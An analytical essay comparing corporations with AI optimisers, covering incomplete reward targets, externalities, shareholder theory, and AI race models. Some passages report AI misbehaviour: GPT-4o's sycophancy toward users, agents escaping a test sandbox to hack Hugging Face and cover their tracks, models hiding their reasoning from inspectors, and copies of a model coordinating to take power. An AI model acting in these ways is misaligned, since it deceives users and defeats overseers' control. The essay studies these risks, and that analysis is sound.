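Software rarely fits the assumption that no seller can influence prices. Suppose a program costs nothing to copy, and three customers value it at $100, $60 and $30. A sole seller that must charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging $60 and selling two copies. The third customer goes without, even though serving her would cost nothing. A price of zero would serve all three but wouldn't pay for writing the program. Frontier AI has the same problem on a much larger scale, because training a model costs far more than using it to answer one more question.

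Missing information can destroy a market, as the economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 with the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer at most $7,000, the average value. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they won't sell, and only the bad cars will be left. Honest sellers and their potential buyers then miss out on trades that would have benefited both.

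People who haven't been born can't buy anything today. Investors represent them to some extent, because someone who owns a forest can profit by keeping it for buyers in fifty years. But nobody earns money by sparing future people a harm they can't pay to avoid. Even a company that knew it would have to pay for the harm would give it little weight, because at an interest rate of 5%, it could cover a $1 million bill due in 100 years by setting aside about $7,600 now.

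### What happens when someone maximises an incomplete target

These failures happen because profit leaves out some of what people care about, as any measurable target does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when pursuing such a target does more harm than good. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and tells a robot to maximise a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.

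Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The limit on resources is that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement much more easily than well-being, so they tell the system to maximise only those two. Suppose it starts with high diversity and well-being:

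| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the target and the total value rise together. After the midpoint, the target keeps rising while the total value falls, ending below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, a robot that fully maximises a fixed, incomplete target will end up below any level of value one names, whatever the target leaves out. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, for any given level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one of the neglected features must be able to get bad enough to bring value below the named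 level.

If profit behaves like these targets, it should track public welfare better when a company is weak than when it is powerful. A corner shop that tries to earn more will probably stock better food and open longer. It can't reach the bottom row of the table, but a company with a billion users and very capable AI might.

The theorem is about a fixed target, but a company's target changes. The $30 charge on paint, for example, makes the factory's profits reflect damage to the river. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that regular updates like this can guarantee improvement, as long as the optimiser sacrifices neglected features only to gain more of the rewarded ones, and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. People must also remain free to change the target. Companies often obstruct such changes by lobbying against new rules, and fast progress in AI makes it harder for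 governments to respond in time. Another remedy is to forbid the optimiser from altering anything outside its target, as a planning law protects a wetland regardless of its value as a car park.

Optimising a target can go wrong even if the target includes the real goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at a useful intermediate goal or go on to the final goal, which gives a very large reward but is followed by a long wait. If designers attach even a small reward to the intermediate goal for its own sake, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there permanently. An AI company that set out to earn money for safety research would have this problem if it came to value the money itself.

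### Contracts that leave things out

Economists have long studied a similar problem between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible situation. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't check every fact.

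Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same limits when they specify rewards. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. They consider such mistakes routine and largely unavoidable, and say designers should plan for incomplete rewards instead of trying to write perfect ones.

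One lesson from economics is that it can be better not to reward what is easy to measure. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to test. A fixed salary gives them less reason to neglect problem-solving, but also less reason to work hard in general. For much the same reason, societies pay judges a salary rather than a fee for each conviction. This is an argument for weakening the profit motive wherever the most important results are hard to measure.

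The other lesson concerns what a contract leaves out. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks round it. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court or a neighbour would treat "don't break things" as part of the agreement. Law and norms fill the gap in her contract, and they are flexible enough to allow for cases where breaking the vase may be right, such as when the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

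A company is in a better position than the robot, since its staff understand norms and can be ashamed of what the company does. When Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, the company had reasons to care, including its employees' ethics and the reactions of customers and advertisers, while the software had none. But if Kuipers is right that a company has no conscience of its own, its restraint depends on staff who notice a likely harm, like the broken vase, and have some power to prevent it. Norms also need time to form. People knew not to break a vase long before anyone wrote a contract for moving boxes, but there was no settled custom about how much a chatbot may flatter a lonely person.

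### Alignment with the operator and with society

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment that AI researchers often conflate. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. It has social alignment if it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

They imagine Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because the system did something its operator didn't want. If he doesn't mind and leaves it running, the failure is social, even though the software and the harm are the same. Better engineering would help only in the first case, because in the second it would make the system better at doing what Mark already wants.

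Social alignment requires some idea of what society wants, but Arrow proved that no voting method short of dictatorship can always turn individual preferences into a consistent ranking of every option. Korinek and Balwit therefore require only that a socially aligned system never go against the rankings people share. People may agree, for example, that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. This standard leaves companies considerable freedom. They can take customers from a rival, because most societies accept the rival's losses, even large ones, as part of fair competition. Korinek and Balwit also warn against relying on a benevolent operator, because someone who sincerely serves humanity but has misjudged what people want becomes a dictator if nobody can correct him.

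### Friedman, Hart and Zingales

In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers should not pursue public welfare directly, even if profit is an imperfect proxy for it. He wrote that executives are employees of the shareholders and should do what the shareholders want, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected. Shareholders who want less pollution can spend their own money on reducing it.

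Friedman's position is less extreme than its reputation because it depends on governments to deal with externalities. It works well for the paint factory if there is a $30 charge, but much worse if the factory has used its profits to defeat the charge or if the harm is too new for anyone to have passed a law.

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accepted that managers should serve shareholders, but denied that shareholders want only money. Their paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, points out that Friedman's division of labour requires shareholders to be able to undo harm as cheaply as the company could avoid it. The factory earns $25 from its last two tonnes and does $60 of harm. If cleaning the river costs $60, the owners could donate the whole $25 and still repair less than half the harm, so they would do better to tell the factory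 not to make those two tonnes. Hart and Zingales proposed letting shareholders vote on such policies. Courts already allow boards enough discretion to follow many of these votes.

Voting also lets shareholders prevent harm at little cost to themselves. Someone who owns 1% of the factory gives up 25 cents of profit to prevent $60 of harm. If her vote were decisive, she would vote against the pollution as long as she valued a neighbour's dollar at even half a cent of her own money. But a buyer who cares only about profit can offer slightly more for everyone's shares. Each small shareholder may then sell, because her own decision won't determine who wins, and the river gets dirtier even though most of them wanted it clean. Hart and Zingales called this tendency "amoral drift".

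I find Hart and Zingales's reply convincing as a correction to Friedman's account of what shareholders want.

It is a weaker answer to his complaint that nobody elected the people making the decision. Votes are proportional to shares, so the rich still have more say, and the people who live by the river may own no shares and so have no vote.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward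 signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users, and they liked it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to interviews with employees in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model felt off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call". As Fortune pointed out, OpenAI's published rules already prohibited the model from flattering people.

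Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Approval was somewhat useful as a proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but its errors tend to favor flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that a single conversation with such a model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. A company that trains on ratings will therefore tend to get more flattery, even if nobody there wants it. Some of the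 harm also falls on the other person in the conflict, who never used the chatbot.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those who keep coming back for it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. So few cases among hundreds of millions of users would hardly change an average rating.

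The withdrawal is partly a success for market feedback. OpenAI reversed a bad decision within days because its customers objected, without a regulator's order, and few government agencies act that fast. But the tests that favoured the release were also market feedback, and more systematic than the complaints. Staff judgement had been right before the release, and the company overruled it. The complaints also dealt only with flattery obvious enough to be funny. The restored version, from late March, was itself too sycophantic according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and it remained the default for months.

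Customers had punished OpenAI for flattering them too clumsily, but they later punished it for flattering them too little, which counts more heavily against relying on users' approval. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less and which experts judged safer, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been so strong. One of his goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December to improve ChatGPT, and Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* adds that he wanted "better use of user signals".

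### Paying companies for the good they do

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a goal gets distorted as it passes through institutions. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures daily active users and investors look at quarterly revenue. The paper proposes an AI-assisted intermediary that would negotiate for thousands of consumers at once and pay suppliers according to how much customers' lives improved, judged by the customers' own standards. A fitness company would earn money when its members stayed healthy, not when they forgot to cancel their subscriptions. A large group could also bargain with a big AI company on more equal terms than any one subscriber can.

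Edelman and colleagues leave open how to measure such benefits, which is difficult even in simple cases. Suppose an intermediary pays an AI health coach $100 for each of its 10,000 clients who feels better after a year, and 6,000 do. If 5,000 of them would have felt better anyway, the intermediary has paid $600,000 for improvements in 1,000 people. It could find this out by comparing the clients with similar people who had no coach, but that costs money and takes time. Someone also has to bear the risk that a client feels worse for reasons unrelated to the coach, such as losing her job.

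The supplier could also cheat in new ways, by recruiting people who were about to recover or by training the coach to persuade clients that they felt wonderful. The second would bring back the flattery problem with more money at stake. Edelman and colleagues want measures that distinguish lasting values from passing wants and resist manipulation, but they acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical. Any fixed measure would also be an incomplete target of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, so the intermediary would have to keep revising it. Unless somebody also paid on behalf of the people downstream, a paint factory could satisfy all its customers while its waste killed the fish in the river.

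## What the comparison with AI can and cannot prove

Companies' abilities and aims somewhat resemble those of the machines that many AI researchers fear. Some people find this reassuring, because humanity has lived with companies for a long time and grown rich. Others conclude that capitalism is the real danger and that fear of AI is a distraction. Still others hope that the tools governments use on companies will also work on AI.

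The resemblance between companies and AI doesn't by itself establish any of these conclusions. A death cap looks much like several edible mushrooms but contains a poison they lack. Anyone who uses companies to predict how AI will behave has to explain what has kept companies from doing worse and address whether the same thing will restrain AI.

### Humanity has survived companies

The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* applied the usual argument for fearing superintelligence to organisations. The economist Robin Hanson made a fuller case for not worrying in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He pointed out that most AI systems are supplied by large organisations, which he called "superintelligent". These organisations can test their products cheaply, and they face lawsuits and embarrassment if the products misbehave.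 They also compete, so customers can leave a supplier whose AI doesn't do what they want. Hanson thought that makers and customers would suffer most of the harm from an AI with the wrong values, which gives them a reason to look for problems. He compared the worst failures to military coups, or to managers stealing from a company's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

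Hanson also denied that society depends mainly on kindness. People rarely seize one another's property, in his view, because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because a group that takes everything by force may itself be the next victim. AI systems could have similar reasons to behave even if they cared nothing for humans.

Hanson did concede that an AI doing work its owners can't follow might use its powers for its own benefit, as self-interested managers do. He thought incentives could limit this, and he said economists had found no evidence that the problem grows as agents become cleverer than their employers. But economists have mostly studied human agents, who differ much less in intelligence than a person and a superintelligence would.

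In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace used companies to test the argument for AI risk. She summarised the argument in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be terrible for humans, and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future. She then applied the same steps to companies. Companies have goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they are better than individuals at accumulating power. The same reasoning therefore implies that companies will probably ruin the future. Grace agreed that they cause real problems, but most people don't expect them to wipe out humanity.

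If the same steps lead to a false conclusion about companies, the argument must be missing something. Grace suggested that the humans who make up companies can rein them in to some extent, and that companies may not be smart enough, or pursue a single set of goals consistently enough, to be as dangerous as the argument concludes. People who think AI is more dangerous than companies should therefore show that AI lacks these limitations. Grace's test can't show that AI has them, and she didn't claim that it did. She concluded that AI risk was a reasonable concern, but could not see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

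Grace also argued that world domination would help with almost any goal but takes so many resources and so much effort that it is hardly ever worth attempting, which may explain why even a ruthless company doesn't try it. She imagined AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within the law. In her scenario, people end up buying far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never looks like the best way to sell more. The argument depends on how much easier a takeover would be for AI than for people, which she regarded as an open factual question.

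The historical record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If companies had carried a 0.5% risk of destroying civilisation in each year since Britain opened its company register in 1844, humanity would still have had about a 40% chance of reaching 2026. So the record is evidence against a large annual risk but not a small one, and it mostly covers companies that relied on people for all their thinking.

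One important difference between AI and those companies is speed. A company often takes months to change its strategy, which gives courts, journalists and rivals time to react. Hanson expected AI to improve quickly but smoothly, as most technologies have, so that no system would get far ahead of its competitors. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* replies that if major advances come sporadically, the leading system could gain a decisive advantage. Even with smooth progress, AI systems might eventually be able to take power from humans by working together, a scenario the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described.

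Copying makes such cooperation easier. A colonel planning a coup has to sound out other officers, and any of them might report him. A thousand copies of one model might all respond to an opportunity the same way without recruiting. But much of what testers learn about one copy should also apply to the others, whereas interviewing one colonel reveals little about other officers.

A company also depends on its staff. If its directors decided to poison a city, they would need chemists, drivers and accountants, most of whom would refuse. AI companies still need people to build data centres and keep the power on, but each job they automate removes someone who could have refused.

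Finally, a company needs the law to exist. A court can freeze its bank account or dissolve the company. An AI model is a set of files, and a copy on someone else's computer can keep running after the model's developer has closed.

One recent incident gives mixed evidence about Hanson's view. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Leigh Phillips, Jacobin, 2026) reports that a large swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, went online against explicit instructions, hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had also escaped during testing. In Hanson's favour, the companies were embarrassed and humanity survived. But Hanson relied on testing to catch such behaviour safely, and these agents escaped during a test. The victim was also Hugging Face, although OpenAI had made the mistake.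 Hanson would extend liability to cases like this, but that requires changing the law, not just trusting existing restraints.

### Capitalism as the real danger

Ted Chiang's 2017 essay began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists believe in this scenario, which most people find absurd, because they are used to companies that behave like the AI, growing as fast as possible and crushing their competitors with no thought for the consequences. The imaginary AI lacks what he called insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. He wrote that the people who run companies presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

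In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander accepted that companies resemble single-minded machines. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objected to the conclusion that companies are the "real" superintelligent AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because both rely on fusion, but nobody would argue that stars are the "real" fusion plants and so engineers will never build one.

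Alexander also distrusted the claim that technologists were projecting, or attributing their own faults to something else, because a clever writer can make that accusation against anyone. Hollywood's harassment problem, for example, is no evidence about whether its celebrities are right to campaign against global warming. He added that the fear of superintelligence came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley, and that well-known scientists and philosophers endorsed it before the billionaires did.

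Some readers thought Alexander had misread an essay about capitalism as an essay about AI, and they were partly right. Chiang called the fears of AI "probably genuine". He rejected the theory that they were a deliberate distraction, because Mark Zuckerberg had much to gain from such a distraction and yet was complacent about AI. Chiang wanted companies to behave better, not to abolish capitalism. But he also wrote that we don't need to worry about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and should worry about Google's market power instead. Alexander was right to read that as a dismissal of the danger from AI.

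He was less fair when he implied, in reply to a reader, that Chiang had made no argument about AI itself, since Chiang had briefly made at least three. Chiang said superintelligence was so poorly defined that it might as easily be a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. He said the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, were no use for physical tasks. And he doubted that a machine could solve problems beyond any human's ability yet never question its goal.

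But these arguments are weak. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that if a superintelligence could take almost any form, some forms would be dangerous. Developers have since built systems far more general than AlphaGo Zero. Chiang's own comparison undermines the last argument and is, if anything, a reason to worry more about AI, because if a company can be powerful without acting on insight, perhaps a machine can too.

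### Fear of AI as a business strategy

By 2026, many who dismissed the danger were more cynical than Chiang. They often used the term "criti-hype", which the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

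The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suggested a more specific motive. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company that has spent billions on a new model may soon lose them to a rival with a newer one. The companies would all be better off if they agreed to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids this, and Chinese developers would keep competing anyway. Fear of superintelligence could lead the government to allow such an agreement and to protect American companies from China.

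In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, now campaign about the danger. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Hinton is an imperfect example of an independent expert because he worked at Google until 2023, but when he resigned he gave up any reason to promote its products.

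Alexander also showed that some executives worried about AI risk long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he hoped AI developers would cooperate to avoid an arms race.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that executives invented the danger to raise money. It weakens Doctorow's theory less, because someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits his company. The companies' motives don't show whether AI is dangerous, because people can profit from the fear of a real danger, as sellers of fire alarms do.

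Unlike Chiang, the media scholar Nick Couldry wrote that the recent fears about AI "were not hype", although the title of his Jacobin article, *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), sounds like Chiang's argument. He relied partly on a September blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki warned that the company was becoming less able to check its models by reading their written reasoning, because the models were getting better at manipulating it. Yet he proposed only to pace the development of self-improving AI, arguing that a company needs it to stay at the frontier. Couldry saw this reasoning as a symptom of capitalism, which he considers the underlying problem.

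On this account, capitalism helps cause the danger from AI, so people don't have to choose which of the two to worry about. Phillips makes a similar case to fellow socialists who dismiss AI risk, reminding them that a real danger can follow false alarms, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

Couldry goes too far when he calls it inevitable that AI developed for economic ends will conflict with human life. As he acknowledges, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model three weeks after Pachocki's post. Ending the profit motive also wouldn't solve every problem he describes. Researchers at a government laboratory might feel less pressure to hurry, but they could find a model's written reasoning just as unreliable.

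*Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recommends distinguishing problems with the technology from problems with the economic and political system around it. One way to do this is to ask whether a problem would remain if someone else owned the AI. A chatbot that muddles facts would still do so if a charity owned it, but the charity would have less reason to put advertisements in its answers.

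### Using company law on machines

Charles Stross called companies "slow AIs" and looked to their history for lessons about the new ones. Besides its official goal, such as making cars or beer, every company needs revenue to survive, and it may manipulate its surroundings to get it. Stross said that governments mainly use regulators to prevent this. Regulation has partly worked for cars. In the 1930s even brakes on all four wheels were optional, and governments later required much safer designs, but by his count cars still kill about 1.25 million people a year.

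Stross described two ways regulators fail. They may side with the industry, often because the people who understand it best have worked in it, or they may act too late. The European Union's rule requiring websites to warn users about cookies, small files that can track them, would have been useful in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. He expected the law to do even worse against true AI, which could change faster than any legislature could respond.

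Whether a tool carries over to AI depends on what it acts on.

| Tool | Why it works on a company | Whether it would work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and damages | Owners lose money | Yes, while a company owns the AI and answers for it |
| Licences and bans | A company needs permission to trade | Partly, since copies may keep running elsewhere |
| Prison sentences | Managers want to stay free | Only on the people in charge of the AI |
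| Leaks, strikes and resignations | The company needs its staff | Less and less as AI replaces staff |
| Inspections | Investigators can read records and question witnesses | Better in some ways, worse in others |

Inspectors can put the same AI model through thousands of invented situations, and if it behaves badly, its maker can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT flattered its users. Nobody can do either with a board of directors. But a model may pass the tests by disguising its reasoning, while a company's records can't alter themselves to satisfy an inspector.

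The tools that depend on staff are the hardest to replace. In September 2026 David Robinson, a safety officer at OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because they thought their employers weren't taking the risks to humanity seriously. Their resignations made headlines, and Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing in October. If AI agents had been doing their jobs, there might have been nobody to resign. Developers could train the agents to refuse or report harmful orders, but that safeguard would depend on having aligned the agents.

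Sanders and Schneier want governments to make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax their profits properly, enforce antitrust law and give them duties to people other than their main shareholders. These reforms act on companies, so they could work however clever the AI becomes, as long as the companies remain in control of it. They could change which systems companies build and who benefits from them. But a company could comply with all of them without knowing how to build a safe system, and a model could hide its reasoning from that company just as well as from any other.

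## Why competing companies may move too fast

The taxes and antitrust rules that reformers propose for AI companies would still let each company decide how fast to build more capable systems. Competition pushes companies to go faster, because a company that does may win customers from its rivals while other people bear much of the risk.

The usual remedies for such externalities work less well as the harm spreads. A government can charge a paint factory for polluting a river, but no government covers the whole world, so a global harm requires treaties. And if the harm is years away and experts disagree about whether it will happen, politicians have little to gain by acting. An AI catastrophe, such as a system that escapes control and kills much of humanity, would have all these features.

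### A harm that the company suffers too

In one respect, an AI catastrophe looks easier to prevent than river pollution, because an AI company would perish along with its customers, whereas the paint factory lost nothing when the fish died. This gives even selfish owners a reason to be careful, but a weak one. If a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, raises the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point, its owners lose $15 billion of expected wealth. Even if the lives of 8.2 billion people are valued at only $100,000 each, humanity's expected loss is $8.2 trillion, of which the owners bear less than 0.2%.

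A simple game shows how this can lead to a race. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each develop AI slowly or fast. If there is no catastrophe, the leading company will be worth $100 billion and the other $20 billion. Companies that move at the same speed are equally likely to lead, so each is worth $60 billion on average. A company that goes fast has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that makes both companies worthless, while one that goes slowly has no chance of causing one. If both go fast, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

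| | Birch goes slowly | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder goes slowly | $60 billion each | Alder $16 billion, Birch $80 billion |
| Alder goes fast | Alder $80 billion, Birch $16 billion | $38.4 billion each |

Alder does better by going fast whatever Birch does. Going fast is worth $80 billion to Alder rather than $60 billion if Birch goes slowly, and $38.4 billion rather than $16 billion if Birch goes fast. The same is true of Birch, so both go fast and face a 36% chance of catastrophe, although both would have preferred $60 billion and no risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If Alder alone speeds up, it gains $20 billion entirely at the expense of Birch, which loses $44 billion.

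If going fast carries a larger risk of catastrophe, say 50%, a company with a slow rival would rather stay slow, because it expects $60 billion that way and $50 billion by speeding up. But if its rival is already going fast, it expects $15 billion by racing and only $10 billion by holding back. It therefore races, even though the total chance of catastrophe is then 75%. The risk from the rival is there whatever the company does, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. Going slowly is always the better choice only when the risk from each fast company exceeds two thirds. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers put in their own probability of doom, and in this example a high enough probability does mean that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

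The people who run these companies presumably also want to live. Suppose Alder's chief executive owns 1% of the company. If the risk is 20% and the rival goes slowly, going fast would raise her expected wealth by $200 million and add a 20% chance of death. She would refuse if she valued her life at more than $1 billion, as many rich people probably do. So greed alone doesn't explain why companies would race when everyone believes the danger is this large. Executives may think the risk is smaller, or that their rivals would be more careless with the same technology. They may also expect the board to replace them if they slow down. An engineer who resigns has even less effect if the company can hire someone nearly as good.

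### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

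A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ and e are both 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Only half of wins avoid disaster, so this would add about half a point to its chance of winning safely. But the team would already have won half the time, and those wins would now be one point less likely to be safe, which takes away half a point. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

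With five teams, each would have only a one-in-five chance of winning without cutting corners, so it has less to lose by cutting them. Safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Here safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity, or doubling μ so that skill counts for more than recklessness, would remove the danger completely.

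The race is more dangerous when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then needs to be only as reckless as it takes to stay ahead of the runner-up, but that is very reckless when the runner-up is close behind. The risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut more corners when they learn that they are close.

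Even in the early model, adding teams doesn't always make things worse. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, only weak teams take risks. Adding teams then makes it less likely that a weak team will win.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a less ambiguous result about the effect of the number of companies, by assuming that companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if one of them succeeds. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching their goal is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a company that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well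 stay in and hope to win.

The same critical number determines whether giving each company more resources lowers the risk. Extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner, but when there are fewer companies than that number, they also spend enough of the extra on safety to lower the risk. In that case, a government that restricted their computing power could make the race more dangerous.

### When rivals can restrain each other

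Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but real companies watch one another for years and can respond. In September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government help.

The model has two companies that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold represents the progress of safety research and institutions, and it rises at a steady rate slower than the companies' full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. When that company is above it, both companies face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. As the gap between that company and the threshold widens, the hazard can rise but never falls. Each company's profits grow with its own capability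 and shrink with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

For example, suppose full-speed progress raises a company's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep level with safety, their profits grow by 5%. The outcome then depends on the hazard of racing:

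| Hazard of racing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | The companies race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing can last |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing can last, but permanent racing can't |

If a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, a rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and a company that chooses safety progresses at a fraction g of full speed, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. When the hazard grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace that hazard with the constant one that would make racing equally profitable.

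Below the lower cutoff, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, because the extra growth outweighs the chance of losing everything, so they don't face a dilemma. The model includes only lost profits, so in this example two companies would agree to take a 4% annual chance of killing everyone. An agreement between them would not help, and anyone who wanted them to slow down would have to bring in other people's interests.

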